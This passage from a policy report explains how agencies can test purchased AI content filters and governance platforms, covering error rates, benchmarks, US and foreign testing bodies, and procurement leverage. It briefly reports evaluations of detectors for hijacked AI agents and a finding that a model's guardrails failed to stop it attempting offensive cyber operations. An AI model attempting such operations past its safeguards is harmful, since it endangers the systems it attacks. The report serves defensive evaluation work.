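| The agency's own test | The agency | The agency | Yes, for the intended use |

The first four rows list the documents a vendor is most likely to have ready. Only the FactSheet might include an error rate, and nobody has checked it. Outsiders have checked the other three, but on different subjects. Sending all four therefore doesn't show that a vendor's filter works. The accountants who examined Parapet's access controls, for example, never looked at the 96% figure on its FactSheet. A buyer may easily trust that figure more because of the accountants' work, especially when the FactSheet and the accountants' report arrive together.

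The certificates can still help an agency decide how far to trust what the vendor writes. A vendor with a recent Type II report and few exceptions probably keeps decent records, so it should be able to produce the test behind its 96%. The agency can request that test through the FactSheet, which already includes a question about whether anyone has studied the system's accuracy and whether the agency can read the study. If the vendor sends a study, the agency can check who ran it, which version they tested and whose messages they used. If the vendor has none, the agency knows before signing that it will have to do the testing itself.

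## How to measure whether a guardrail works

Suppose Parapet's maker has no study to send, so the pay office tests the filter itself. Staff collect harmful and ordinary messages, label them under the office's own policy and run them through Parapet. The detection rate, or recall, is the share of harmful messages that the filter flags. The false-alarm rate is the share of ordinary messages that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged messages that are harmful.

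Unlike detection and false-alarm rates, precision depends on how common harmful messages are. A buyer who overlooks precision can badly misjudge how much work a filter will create.

### One million prompts

A chatbot might receive one million prompts a year, of which 1,000 are harmful. If its filter has a detection rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, it flags 950 of the harmful prompts. It also flags 1% of the 999,000 ordinary ones, or 9,990. Staff therefore receive 10,940 flags, and the precision is 950 ÷ 10,940, or about 8.7%.

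Checking every flag at three minutes each takes staff 547 hours a year, about 500 of them spent on ordinary questions. A reviewer who finds ten or eleven harmless prompts for every harmful one may well start clearing flags without reading them. If the office instead let the filter block prompts without review, 9,990 ordinary questions would go unanswered. Either way, the filter misses 50 harmful prompts, and staff who read only the flags never see them.

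A better detection rate would hardly help with the workload. Raising it to 99% increases precision only to 9.0%, whereas cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% increases precision to 49%. The share of harmful prompts matters just as much, as the table shows for the original filter.

| Harmful prompts per million | Correct flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (0.1%) | 950 | 9,990 | 8.7% |
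| 20,000 (2%) | 19,000 | 9,800 | 66% |
| 80,000 (8%) | 76,000 | 9,200 | 89% |
| 500,000 (50%) | 475,000 | 5,000 | 99% |

*PreAct-Bench* (2026) puts malicious queries at roughly 8% of real-world use. A chatbot that only answers questions about pay, and only for soldiers who log in, probably receives a much smaller share. Test sets usually contain a much larger one. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, audited eleven evaluations of software that detects when an attacker has taken control of an AI agent. Attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the mixed test sets, and none of the evaluations varied that share. One of their own detectors ranked a hijacked session above a clean one about 88 times in 100. With attacks in 2% of sessions, its precision was 7.6%, or about 12 false alerts for every real one.

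Many filters give each message a score, and the customer decides how high the score must be to trigger a flag. A lower threshold catches more harmful messages but also flags more safe ones. *Iris Content Guard* (2026) reports that its filter caught 78.6% of one group of harmful items when allowed to flag 5% of safe ones, and 88.6% when allowed to flag 10%. Some products are hard to adjust because nearly all their scores are close to 0 or 1.

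The right threshold depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) gives a formula for the average cost per message: the share of ordinary messages times the false-alarm rate, plus the share of harmful messages times the miss rate times the relative cost of a miss. Among the general-purpose language models Hu tested as filters, OLMo-2-7B flagged 10% of harmless items and missed 54% of harmful ones, while Qwen2.5-32B flagged 19% and missed 9%. If one prompt in 1,000 is harmful, OLMo has the lower average cost unless a miss is at least 194 times as bad as a false alarm. The pay office might reasonably judge that missing a suicide threat is that bad but missing a mild insult is not, in which case it needs different thresholds for the two.

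### What five successes prove

Suppose Parapet's salesperson types in five abusive messages and the filter stops them all. If the filter's true miss rate is m and the messages are a random sample, the chance of stopping n in a row is (1 − m)^n. The 95% upper bound on the miss rate is the value of m at which that chance falls to 5%, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For five messages the bound is about 45%, meaning that a filter that misses 45% of abuse would still pass this test about one time in 20.

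The office would need 59 messages without a miss to bring the bound down to 5%, and about 300 to bring it down to 1%. A good product can also easily fail a small test. A filter that misses only 3% of abuse would get through 59 messages without a miss about one time in six. The same formula works for false alarms, but the office may need far more messages. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, it would have to run about 3,000 ordinary messages without a false alarm.

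All of this assumes that the test messages are a random sample of those the filter will face. In a sales demonstration or a five-minute marketplace video, the vendor chooses the messages and can rehearse them, so five successes show only that the filter can stop those five messages. Its miss rate in use could exceed even the 45% bound.

The office can draw ordinary messages at random from the chatbot's logs. Harmful ones are harder to find. If one message in 1,000 is harmful, staff would have to read about 300,000 to collect 300. They will probably have to gather some from complaints and write others, which makes the result less certain than the formula suggests. They should not rely on messages that an existing filter has flagged, because those leave out everything the filter missed.

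### Independent comparisons

Few offices can test a dozen products, but published comparisons can help them draw up a shortlist. *Lost in Localization* (Chua, Tan and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, and a Singaporean university, is one of the most relevant to government. The researchers built a test set called RabakBench from 1,341 messages in Singlish, the local English-based creole, and translated them into Chinese, Malay and Tamil. They ran 13 guardrails at their default settings and reported F1, the harmonic mean of detection and precision. The table gives five of the results, in per cent.

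| Guardrail | Singlish | Chinese | Malay | Tamil | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 79.0 | 82.5 | 84.3 | 83.3 | 82.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 81.7 | 86.6 | 81.6 | 76.7 | 81.7 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 60.5 | 54.2 | 65.9 | 73.8 | 63.6 |
| WildGuard | 78.9 | 68.8 | 39.0 | 2.3 | 47.3 |
| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | 66.5 | 0.6 | 18.5 | 0.6 | 21.5 |

Among other commercial services, Google's Model Armor averaged 69.5%, Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety 66.2% and OpenAI's moderation service 51.1%. Slang caused false alarms as well as misses. Most of the guardrails treated "jump down MRT track", a Singlish expression of frustration, as a serious risk of self-harm, and soldiers use many similar expressions.

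About a fifth of the messages came from a process that searched for mistakes by five particular guardrails, including Amazon's, Microsoft's and OpenAI's, which puts those products at a disadvantage in the ranking. By contrast, gpt-oss-safeguard received RabakBench's own list of harms as its policy. Because 76.6% of the messages are unsafe, a filter that flagged every message would score about 87% on the usual definition of F1, higher than the average of any product tested. A high score on this set is therefore weak evidence that a guardrail raises few false alarms. In *Exstill*, three guards raised more false alarms than the developers' own: gpt-oss-safeguard and two smaller Qwen3Guard models, from the two families at the top of this table.

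A guardrail's detection rate can vary as much between subjects as between languages. *Poly-Guard* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 guardrails on more than 100,000 safe and unsafe examples, which language models wrote from over 150 real policies. Some of the researchers and funding came from Virtue AI, an AI security firm. These are some of the detection rates, in per cent.

| Guardrail | Messaging | Finance | Law | Cybersecurity |
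|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3B | 81.6 | 86.0 | 74.3 | 90.0 |
| WildGuard | 85.1 | 77.1 | 63.8 | 86.2 |
| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | 27.9 | 53.0 | 33.1 | 79.7 |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 12.7 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 1.8 |

Azure's filter checks for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. A request for help with insider trading is outside that scope, so the zero for finance doesn't mean the product is broken. Buyers should compare the harms a product covers with their own policy before looking at any score.

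A guardrail that detects most unsafe content can also flag a lot of safe content. Half of the examples in Poly-Guard are safe, and Granite Guardian's F1 score for messaging implies that it flagged nearly half of those. Kang and colleagues wrote the safe examples to resemble the unsafe ones, so the false positive rate on ordinary traffic should be lower. The guardrails also tended to do better on whole conversations than on single messages, which is a reason to test a filter on the format it will receive.

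*When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) reports both kinds of error on a test set of 1,100 harmful medical queries and 1,000 harmless clinical questions. OpenAI's moderation service caught 46.0% of the harmful queries and blocked 0.2% of the harmless ones. Llama Guard 3 1B caught 98.6% and blocked 7.4%. At those rates, in the example of one million prompts, Llama Guard would catch 526 more harmful prompts than OpenAI's service and raise nearly 72,000 more false alarms, or about 137 for each extra harmful prompt caught. OpenAI's false-alarm rate is a shaky estimate because it rests on only two blocked questions.

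The same study found that ShieldGemma 2B, a small guard model from Google, caught 98.5% of the harmful medical queries, but Kang and colleagues found that it caught none of the harmful messages about finance or law. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) explains that such results can differ because a score depends on the test set-up, the messages sampled and any overlap with the training data, as well as on the system.

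An average error rate can also hide which users the errors affect. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) audited five commercial moderation services with five million queries and found that all of them missed too much hate speech that avoids slurs. The services also wrongly flagged people who were arguing against hate speech or reclaiming slurs used against them. Some of the versions tested dated from 2023, so the exact rates may have changed, but an agency can still check whether its own false alarms fall mainly on one group of users. *CivicShield* warns that a wrongful refusal from a government chatbot does the most harm to elderly people, non-native speakers and people with disabilities.

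### Vendors' figures and independent ones

WildGuard's developers reported an average F1 of 86.1% on English benchmarks, but it scored only 47.3% on RabakBench. This comparison makes the developers' figure look worse than it was, because most of the drop comes from Malay and Tamil. In Singlish, the closest of the four languages to English, WildGuard scored 78.9%. The developers' figure was therefore a fair guide for a buyer with English-speaking users, but useless if the users spoke Tamil.

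Other figures are harder to compare. In *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces the general availability of industry-leading image content filters* (2025), AWS promises to block "up to 88%" of harmful content in text and images. Kang and colleagues measured detection rates between 27% and 80% for Bedrock, depending on the subject, but they tested only text. The 88% is also a maximum, and a buyer needs to know the rate on typical messages. *Gate AI* (2026), from a competing vendor, traces one of the security firm Lakera's figures to Lakera's internal benchmark and a model tuned for each customer. A customer might get that performance after tuning but could not expect it from the product as delivered.

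Testing every product on the office's own hidden messages removes most of these differences, as long as each vendor uses the version and threshold it would deliver.

### When a result expires

A test result applies to one version of a guardrail. OpenAI tells customers that it plans to upgrade its moderation model continuously, and that rules based on the model's scores may need recalibrating. Published evidence can also be out of date. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) is dated June 2026, but its evaluations are from September 2024 and do not cover newer datasets or models.

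An old test result can also understate how well a guardrail works after it has been updated. According to AWS's *Safeguard tiers for guardrails policies*, Bedrock's Classic tier supports only English, French and Spanish. If Chua and colleagues tested that tier, its scores near zero in Chinese and Tamil would be expected. AWS announced a Standard tier in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces tiers for content filters and denied topics* (2025). It supports up to 60 languages, but customers have to opt in. A buyer therefore has to know which tier a test covered and which one its own contract includes. A newer version can also do worse on some kinds of content. Kang and colleagues found that Llama Guard's average F1 on a set of social media messages rose from 29% in version 1 to 61% in version 4, but its score on hate speech fell from 78% in version 3 to 73% in version 4.

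A test result can become outdated even if the guardrail stays the same, because the AI model it is used with may change. *RAIL Guard* (2026) tested its own guardrail on AI agents that use tools. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the agent did something unsafe 2.4% of the time when the guardrail checked only text, the lowest rate, and 6.8% of the time when it checked each action before the agent took it. With GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, checking text barely helped and checking actions worked much better. An office that switches models could therefore end up with the wrong kind of guardrail.

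The chatbot's use can change too. If the pay office opens it to soldiers' families or lets it answer questions about housing, the old test set no longer represents the filter's inputs. A detector that works well in one setting can fail badly in another. Abbasi and colleagues tested one that separated hijacked from clean sessions almost perfectly when it was trained and tested on the same benchmark. When they trained it on a different benchmark, it did no better than chance on the original one.

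Public test sets also become less useful over time. Developers may train a model on the test questions, either deliberately or by accident when they collect text from the web, and the model can then score well from memory. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that the meaning of a score depends on the benchmark's age and exposure. Hidden test messages, like the office's own, stay useful longer. The office can rerun them whenever the guardrail or the chatbot changes, and add a new sample from the logs every few months to catch changes in use.

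### Evidence for a governance platform

A governance platform does not block anything, so it has no detection rate in the sense that a guardrail does. It is meant to help an organisation know which AI systems it runs, who is responsible for them and which risks need attention, and an agency can check each of these.

An evaluation can start by checking whether the inventory is complete. Suppose the platform lists 60 AI systems. An auditor who has not seen the list searches purchase records and network traffic and finds 40 systems, of which 30 (75%) are also on the platform. If the two lists are independent, the platform holds about 75% of all the agency's systems, so the agency has about 60 ÷ 0.75 = 80, including about ten that appear on neither list. The true total is probably higher, because a chatbot that an employee uses on a personal account is likely to be missing from both lists.

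The auditor can then pick 30 entries at random and compare them with the running systems. An entry may name an owner who left last year or a model that the vendor has since replaced. A complete inventory full of outdated entries would give managers false confidence.

Even accurate records are only evidence about process. To test whether the platform affects decisions, the agency could register a few dummy systems with deliberate faults, such as a missing risk assessment or test results for the wrong version, and count how many are approved. It should also register some sound, low-risk systems and measure how long approval takes, since delaying sound systems is a kind of false alarm.

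An agency could use a drill to test whether the platform helps in an emergency. The agency announces that a particular language model has a serious fault, and asks staff to list every system that uses it and contact the owners. If this took nine days before the platform arrived and takes two hours now, the platform has helped. The agency also has to run the drill before buying, so that it has a baseline.

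Showing that a platform prevents harm is the hardest part. Comparing incident counts before and after its introduction could mislead, because staff with a better reporting system will report more incidents. An agency with 20 offices could introduce the platform in ten randomly chosen offices and in the other ten a year later. During that year, outside reviewers who don't know which offices have the platform could examine a sample of the AI systems in use across all 20 and count their serious faults. Unlike a review of records, this comparison would measure faults in the systems themselves, though with only 20 offices it could miss a modest benefit.

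## Who tests AI tools and who checks the testers

An office without the staff to run tests like these would want to use someone else's results. Three US bodies look like possible sources: the CDAO in the defence department, GSA with its USAi platform, and a small centre in the Commerce Department that tests AI models. All three work mainly on models, so they could give the pay office some help in choosing a chatbot but very little in choosing a filter.

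### Testing in the defence department

In February 2024 the department began a pilot with Scale AI to develop ways of evaluating AI models for military use. Scale AI now sells both AI and AI testing through Carahsoft. *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking*, an undated Federation of American Scientists memo by a policy fellow, argues that efforts like this pilot are too narrow and too dependent on vendors, and that the department still lacks standard, enforceable safety benchmarks. It recommends that Tradewinds require vendors to run their products through benchmarks before any award, and that the department's own staff also test the products by attacking them. The results would give buyers evidence that a pitch video lacks. But the memo focuses on command systems, planning models and drones, and a guardrail would need its own benchmark.

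Congress has since ordered a broader effort to standardize how the department assesses AI models. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (AGORA, 2025) puts the CDAO in charge of a team from across the department, which must finish a standard assessment framework, including performance standards and testing procedures, by June 2027. The department must then use it to assess every "major" AI system by January 2028.

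The pay chatbot could well count as major. The definition covers deployed systems with at least 500 users a year that support the department's work, including human resources, and that affect an information system whose compromise would do serious harm. Parapet's status is less clear. The framework concerns AI models, so it should apply to a guardrail built on a language model but not to a simple keyword filter. Even if Parapet is covered, assessors might treat it as part of the chatbot and never count its errors separately. A product that the department uses only to test other systems would probably be exempt, because the definition excludes research, testing or evaluation systems that are not deployed in operations.

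The law requires briefings to congressional committees but does not require the department to publish its assessments, so a buyer browsing Tradewinds might never see them.

The CDAO takes on this work after the department moved the office under the under secretary for research and engineering in 2025. Some analysts warned that the move could bury its AI work. Andrew Mapes, a senior CDAO official, told Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that the office could now move faster. The CDAO's account of its approach also puts speed first and promises "calculated risks".

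The department's weapons-testing office is separate and has lost capacity. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that after large staff cuts in 2025, the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. The office would never have tested a pay chatbot, but the cuts make it a poor source of spare testers.

### GSA's USAi

USAi lets federal employees try generative AI models before their agencies decide what to buy. More than 25 agencies were using it by June 2026, and GSA planned to add 16 more by the end of the year (Bordoloi, 2026, *GSA Plans to Expand AI Evaluation Platform to 16 More Federal Agencies*). Agencies pay a platform fee plus the cost of what they use.

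NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026) announced in March that CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, would help GSA develop ways to evaluate performance, security and functionality on the platform. GSA said in its own announcement that the centre would help it choose and interpret benchmarks and run hands-on tests in real federal workflows.

The agreement covers AI models and services in general, and neither announcement mentions guardrails or includes a promise to publish scores. The pay office may find the guidelines and checklists that the two bodies agreed to write for other agencies more useful. For example, a checklist question about whose messages a vendor used in its tests would work as well for a filter as for a chatbot, though the pay office would still have to run the test.

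### The Commerce Department's testing centre

The NIST centre began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, its mandate is to test what commercial models can do in areas such as hacking and biological or chemical weapons, and to look for security flaws and hidden behaviour in foreign models. The mandate does not mention assurance tools. The centre works with developers through voluntary agreements.

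The centre does test one kind of safeguard, the protections supplied with a model. A letter from Congress to the Commerce Department (Khanna, 2026) quotes a preliminary evaluation by the centre and its British counterpart, which found that the guardrails on Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese firm Moonshot, did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. An agency that buys a separate filter learns nothing about that filter from such tests.

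In April the White House removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, after four days, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. In May the Commerce Department took down a web page about testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft, and in June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its model assessments. Bennet (2026) reported in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* that the next director, Chris Fall, left in July after three months and that NIST's head, Arvind Raman, became acting director. Khanna cites reports that the White House forced Fall out too.

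In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, put the centre's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Critics of the new reporting line fear that officials could soften or suppress findings to suit the industry, while others hope that closeness to the president will bring the centre more money. The main concern for a buyer is whether the centre could publish a bad result for a large American supplier, and the events of June give some reason to doubt that it could.

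The halt on publication was partial. NIST's list of the centre's work includes an entry on GLM-5.3, a Chinese model released in August, and a draft evaluation guide open for comment until February 2027. But the models named in the recent entries are Chinese, and few federal agencies are likely to buy them.

Some federal testing has also become classified. An executive order of 2 June told the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency to build a classified process for measuring models' hacking ability. The NSA's director decides when to share assessments with developers and researchers. Senator Ted Budd's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026) supports the security work but argues that publishing findings lets other researchers build on them. There are good reasons to keep a list of a model's most dangerous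 abilities secret, but those reasons do not apply to data on how often a content filter blocks a question about housing allowance.

| Body | What it tests | Method | Published results | Visible to a marketplace buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDAO | AI models for defence use | Pilot benchmarks; standard framework due in June 2027 | Not required by section 1533 | No, a Tradewinds listing carries the vendor's video |
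| GSA, through USAi | Generative AI models | Benchmarks and trials in federal workflows | No commitment in the March announcements | Only if the agency uses the platform |
| CAISSI | Dangerous capabilities and security flaws in models | Evaluations, some under voluntary agreements with developers | Some, recently on Chinese models | No, the buyer has to look on NIST's website |

NIST's published methods are more useful to a buyer of guardrails than its model results. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* sought comments on a guide to testing language models with benchmarks. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes a second draft, which NIST released in August, with a four-stage method that organisations can use to design tests around their own objectives.

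NIST has also drawn attention to construct validity, which means that a test measures what it is supposed to measure. If Parapet's maker claims that the filter detects abuse but tests it only on messages containing slurs, the test measures slur detection and doesn't support the broader claim, even if the results are calculated correctly.

### An assurance case for a purchased guardrail

The CDAO's staff have worked on a fuller answer with researchers from Johns Hopkins University and MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the government. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) proposes a process in which the people responsible for a system make claims about what must be true of it and assemble evidence for each one. The result is an "assurance case", a structured argument that the system will do its job within a defined scope,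 without unacceptable risk, for as long as it is in use.

The process has three phases: preparing for assurance, establishing it and maintaining it. Kapusta and colleagues describe these phases for AI systems in general, but their meaning for Parapet is fairly clear.

To prepare, the pay office describes the need, the users, the system's parts and how people might misuse it. It then breaks the general claim into smaller ones. For example, Parapet might have to stop 95% of abusive messages written by soldiers, block no more than 2% of ordinary ones, and pass every suicide threat to a person. For each claim, the office decides in advance what evidence would be enough and who has the authority to accept it.

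In the second phase, the office tests, analyses, fixes and retests. Suppose Parapet stops only 80% of the abuse because it does not recognise barracks slang. Its maker lowers the threshold, and the filter now stops 96%. The office also has to check that the fix has not made anything else worse, and it finds that false alarms have risen from 1.5% to 6%. The second claim now fails, so the maker has to retrain the model or find another fix. The phase ends only when the people named in the plan have reviewed and accepted the whole case.

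The third phase lasts as long as the filter is in use. The office monitors errors, collects complaints, tracks versions and investigates incidents. It also reassesses Parapet at regular intervals and after any major change. The maker could switch to a cheaper language model without losing its FedRAMP certification, but the switch would trigger a new assessment.

A single argument about the whole system would be a large improvement on a set of unrelated certificates because it makes missing tests easier to notice. In an example from Kapusta and colleagues, penetration testers check a robot's software while a safety board checks its machinery. Both can be satisfied even though neither has asked whether a doctored image could make the robot move dangerously.

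But Kapusta and colleagues wrote mainly for a system's developers, who know more about it than a buyer does. The first phase calls for details of the algorithms, the data and the reasons for the design, and only Parapet's maker or the supplier of its model has these. Before signing, the office would need to make sure the contract gives it access to this information and notice of new versions.

The framework also does not specify an acceptable error rate, a testing method or a division of roles. This makes it usable for very different systems, but it also allows a lenient office to accept a weak case. It does not require outside reviewers. Kapusta and colleagues acknowledge that programmes will need more detail before they can apply it.

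### A trial of outside assurance

Kim and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon University, designed their prototype for assessors who do not work for the team that built or runs the system. It has four components:

- A responsibility matrix shows how far each group, from leaders and developers to users and affected communities, is involved at each stage of a system's life.
- An interview protocol gives the assessor questions for each group.
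- A maturity matrix grades the work at each stage as lagging, basic, intermediate or industry-leading, with separate grades for the process and for its outcome.
- A report template turns the grades into one of four overall ratings and a list of recommended improvements.

The lowest overall rating is for cases in which the assessor did not get enough access to judge. Public buyers could usefully adopt this rating, and it would have been an honest result for FedRAMP's first review of Microsoft's GCC High.

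Two of the researchers tried the prototype on two real systems. The first tagged business documents at a large private firm, which had already retired it. The second helped a public agency allocate housing assistance and was still in testing. The team interviewed four people about the first system and seven about the second. It also showed the prototype to six experts in assurance, auditing or governance.

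The interviews turned up problems that a benchmark would miss. The firm built the document tool partly because managers wanted to show they were doing something with AI, despite little evidence that it was feasible. It had hardly consulted the intended users, and one designer described "building something that no one was asking for". In the housing project, a user wanted to know how the model affected people but had no way to find out. If assessors had asked about the document tool's purpose at the start, the firm might have avoided the cost of building it.

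The trial supports the interview half of the method much better than the outcomes half. The researchers did not collect the systems' data, performance records or documentation, so the trial did not show whether the matrix can judge how well a system works. The same team designed the prototype and applied it, both times to work already done. Kim and colleagues call their evidence exploratory. The work was funded by NIST and a university centre sponsored by PwC, an accounting firm that sells assurance services.

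The experts mostly found the prototype clear and thorough, though one thought it too high-level and another thought it less suitable for general-purpose AI. Several wanted changes for organisations that use somebody else's model, which would include many guardrail makers. The most serious objection came from a lawyer at a car company, who could not imagine any organisation they had worked with "subjecting themselves to third-party assurance". A government buyer, unlike a researcher, can respond by refusing to buy from vendors that won't agree to it.

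### Britain's plan to professionalise assessors

The UK government's *Trusted Third-Party AI Assurance Roadmap*, published by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology in September 2025, favoured certifying individual assessors first. It also considered certifying the processes they follow and accrediting the firms that employ them, but those options depend more heavily on technical standards that were still immature.

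The department planned to bring together professional bodies, standards organisations and others in a consortium to write a voluntary code of ethics, then a skills framework, and to work out what information companies should give their assessors. The department also planned an £11 million fund for new assurance methods.

These are foundations for a certification scheme. A code and a skills framework would help a buyer interview an assessor, but a buyer can't require a certified assessor until there is a register to choose from, which the roadmap left for later. Certifying an assessor also doesn't establish the quality of a product, since a well-qualified assessor could reasonably find that Parapet is poor.

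British public bodies buy AI through arrangements older than the roadmap. The Crown Commercial Service, then the central buying agency, opened a purchasing system for AI in 2020, so the roadmap did not influence its original entry conditions. Buyers who want independent assurance under arrangements like these have to ask for it in the requirements for each purchase.

### Singapore's paired testing

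Singapore's government began with a tool, AI Verify, which it launched in 2022. The tool combines software tests of a system, for qualities such as fairness and robustness, with a checklist about how the organisation manages it. Companies can run it themselves. It sets no pass mark and does not guarantee that a system is safe, so a buyer who is told that a company has used AI Verify learns which questions the company considered, but not how well it did on them.

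In 2025 the AI Verify Foundation, which looks after the tool, and Singapore's media and technology regulator ran the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which paired 17 organisations using generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. Each pair worked on a real application, so the testers had to deal with the organisation's own documents, users and risks rather than a model in isolation.

The first of the foundation's four practical lessons was to test for the risks that matter in the particular setting, because a general list of AI risks will include many irrelevant ones and may omit the important ones. The second was not to expect suitable test data to exist already. The pay office would have the same problem, since no public data set contains soldiers' questions about allowances.

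The third was to examine the steps inside the application as well as its answers. A chatbot may give a correct answer after retrieving the wrong regulation, and a tester who sees only the answer will miss a fault that could cause a wrong answer next time. The fourth was to take care when using one language model to judge another's output. The model can mark thousands of answers cheaply, but people have to check a sample of its marks to keep its mistakes from distorting the test results.

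The pilot provides better evidence about how to test than about any particular product. It did not certify the applications or accredit the testing firms, and organisations that volunteer for a public trial are probably more willing than most to open their systems. Still, 17 organisations let outsiders in, which partly answers the car company lawyer. In July 2025, Singapore followed the pilot with a continuing sandbox that pairs organisations with testing firms in the same way.

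### Certify products, accredit testers or leave it to buyers

A government that wanted better evidence about guardrails could have a central body test and certify each product, accredit testing firms for buyers to hire, or leave testing to each buyer, as the United States largely does now. A rough calculation using only invented prices illustrates how the costs compare.

Suppose 200 offices each want a filter and 20 products are on sale. If a central test costs $40,000 and each product has four significant releases a year, certification costs $3.2 million a year, almost a third of CAISSI's budget. If each office instead tests three products on its own messages at $10,000 each, the total is $6 million. If the offices hire accredited firms to run those tests at $15,000 each, they spend $9 million, plus perhaps $1 million to run the accreditation scheme.

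| Design | Yearly cost in the example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Certify products | $3.2 million | One test set cannot suit every buyer, and each new version needs a new test |
| Accredit testers | $10 million | A competent tester may still want to please whoever pays |
| Leave it to buyers | $6 million | Many offices lack the skill or time, and repeat one another's work |

Certification is the cheapest of the three only if about 107 or more offices want a filter. With fewer, buyers' own tests cost less, at $30,000 an office. A certifier would also have to choose a standard. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) cites a collection of more than 1,400 AI and AI-related standards, and warns that firms do not know which to follow or whom to hire to check them. Once a certificate exists, makers will train their products to pass its test.

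Accreditation is better suited to variety because testers can use each office's own messages. It also makes the accreditor responsible for checking the testers. The accreditor could send every firm the same filter, one it has already found to catch 90% of a large pool of abusive messages. A firm that tests the filter on 300 messages drawn at random from that pool should report a catch rate between about 87% and 93%, 19 times out of 20. A firm that reports 97% has probably made a mistake or been too lenient.

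This exercise would catch incompetence more reliably than bias. A firm will be careful when it knows the accreditor is watching, but may be less careful when a vendor is paying and could switch to another tester. The remedy is for the buyer or a central body to choose and pay the tester. Small offices would find that hard to afford, so without public money, vendors would most likely go on paying even under accreditation.

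Leaving tests to buyers is valuable because it produces evidence that fits how the tool will be used. The approach fails when buyers do not test, and when they do, other offices usually cannot see the results.

The designs work better in combination. If central tests let each office cut its shortlist from three filters to one, the 200 offices would spend $2 million on their own tests. Adding the $3.2 million for certification brings the total to $5.2 million, compared with $6 million without central tests. The saving depends on the central ranking predicting local performance reasonably well. This is doubtful for some buyers because guardrails' scores differ widely across languages and subjects, so an office whose users write mostly in Tamil, for example, should keep a longer shortlist.

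The framework due in June 2027 must include a procedure for the defence department to use other agencies' assessments of AI models, which would give that department, at least, part of the legal basis for sharing results. If GSA tested a dozen guardrails on USAi and released the results to other agencies, the pay office could start from those results and spend its own money testing how the guardrails handle soldiers' slang.

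## How purchasing conditions become safety standards

None of the three federal testing bodies publishes error rates for separate guardrails, but the government can make vendors produce evidence by refusing to buy without it. A single pay office has little leverage, but federal agencies together have far more, and the White House has issued several memos on what they should demand when buying AI. If vendors end up meeting a demand for all their customers, it becomes a de facto standard that firms follow because buyers insist on it, even though no law imposes it on the whole market.

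### From a memo to the market

A purchasing condition spreads in five steps, and it can stall at any of them.

1. The White House budget office (OMB) tells agencies in a memo what to demand. The memo has to stay in force long enough for agencies to act on it.
2. Agencies write the demand into a contract clause. A memo binds agencies but not vendors, so nothing reaches a vendor until the wording is in its contract, and the wording has to be specific enough for an official to check.
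3. The prime contractor, which is the firm that signs with the government, passes the duty to its suppliers. They must want the sale enough to accept, and the prime contractor needs some way of telling whether they comply.
4. Vendors build one product for everybody. They do this only if meeting the condition for all customers costs less than keeping a separate government version, and less than giving up government sales.
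5. Other governments copy the text. It has to make sense outside federal law, and the copying government needs enough buying power to get vendors to accept it. FedRAMP's spread to the states and the GovAI FactSheet's spread from San José show that requirements can travel this way.

The fourth step depends on the vendor's costs and profits. Suppose Parapet's maker earns $600,000 a year in profit from federal customers, and maintaining a separate federal version would cost $400,000 a year. A new purchasing condition requires the maker to test every release and report any drop in performance. Doing this for all customers costs $150,000, so the maker does. A bank that uses Parapet then gets better testing without asking for it.

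A condition might also require the maker to switch off some of Parapet's default blocks, which commercial customers like. Switching them off for everyone would lose the maker $900,000 in other business, so it would build the federal version and the bank's version would stay the same. If federal customers brought in only $300,000, the maker would leave the federal market instead. Duties to test and report should therefore spread more easily than demands that other customers dislike.

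### Three budget office memos

OMB issued two memos on AI in April 2025. The White House (2025) announcement included a complaint from the federal chief information officer's office that "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes" had held back agencies' use of AI. The memos are thus meant to increase the use of AI as well as control its risks.

M-25-21 covers how agencies use AI. Its strictest rules are for high-impact AI, such as a system that decides who receives an allowance. According to the National Law Review, agencies must ensure adequate human oversight, offer remedies or appeals to people affected by the AI's decisions, and stop or pause any high-impact use that doesn't meet the minimum practices. They must also publish an inventory of their AI uses at least once a year, along with any waivers and the reasons for them. The deadline for meeting the minimum practices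 was April 2026. The penalty applies to the agency, which has to stop using the system, and affects the vendor only through the loss of a customer.

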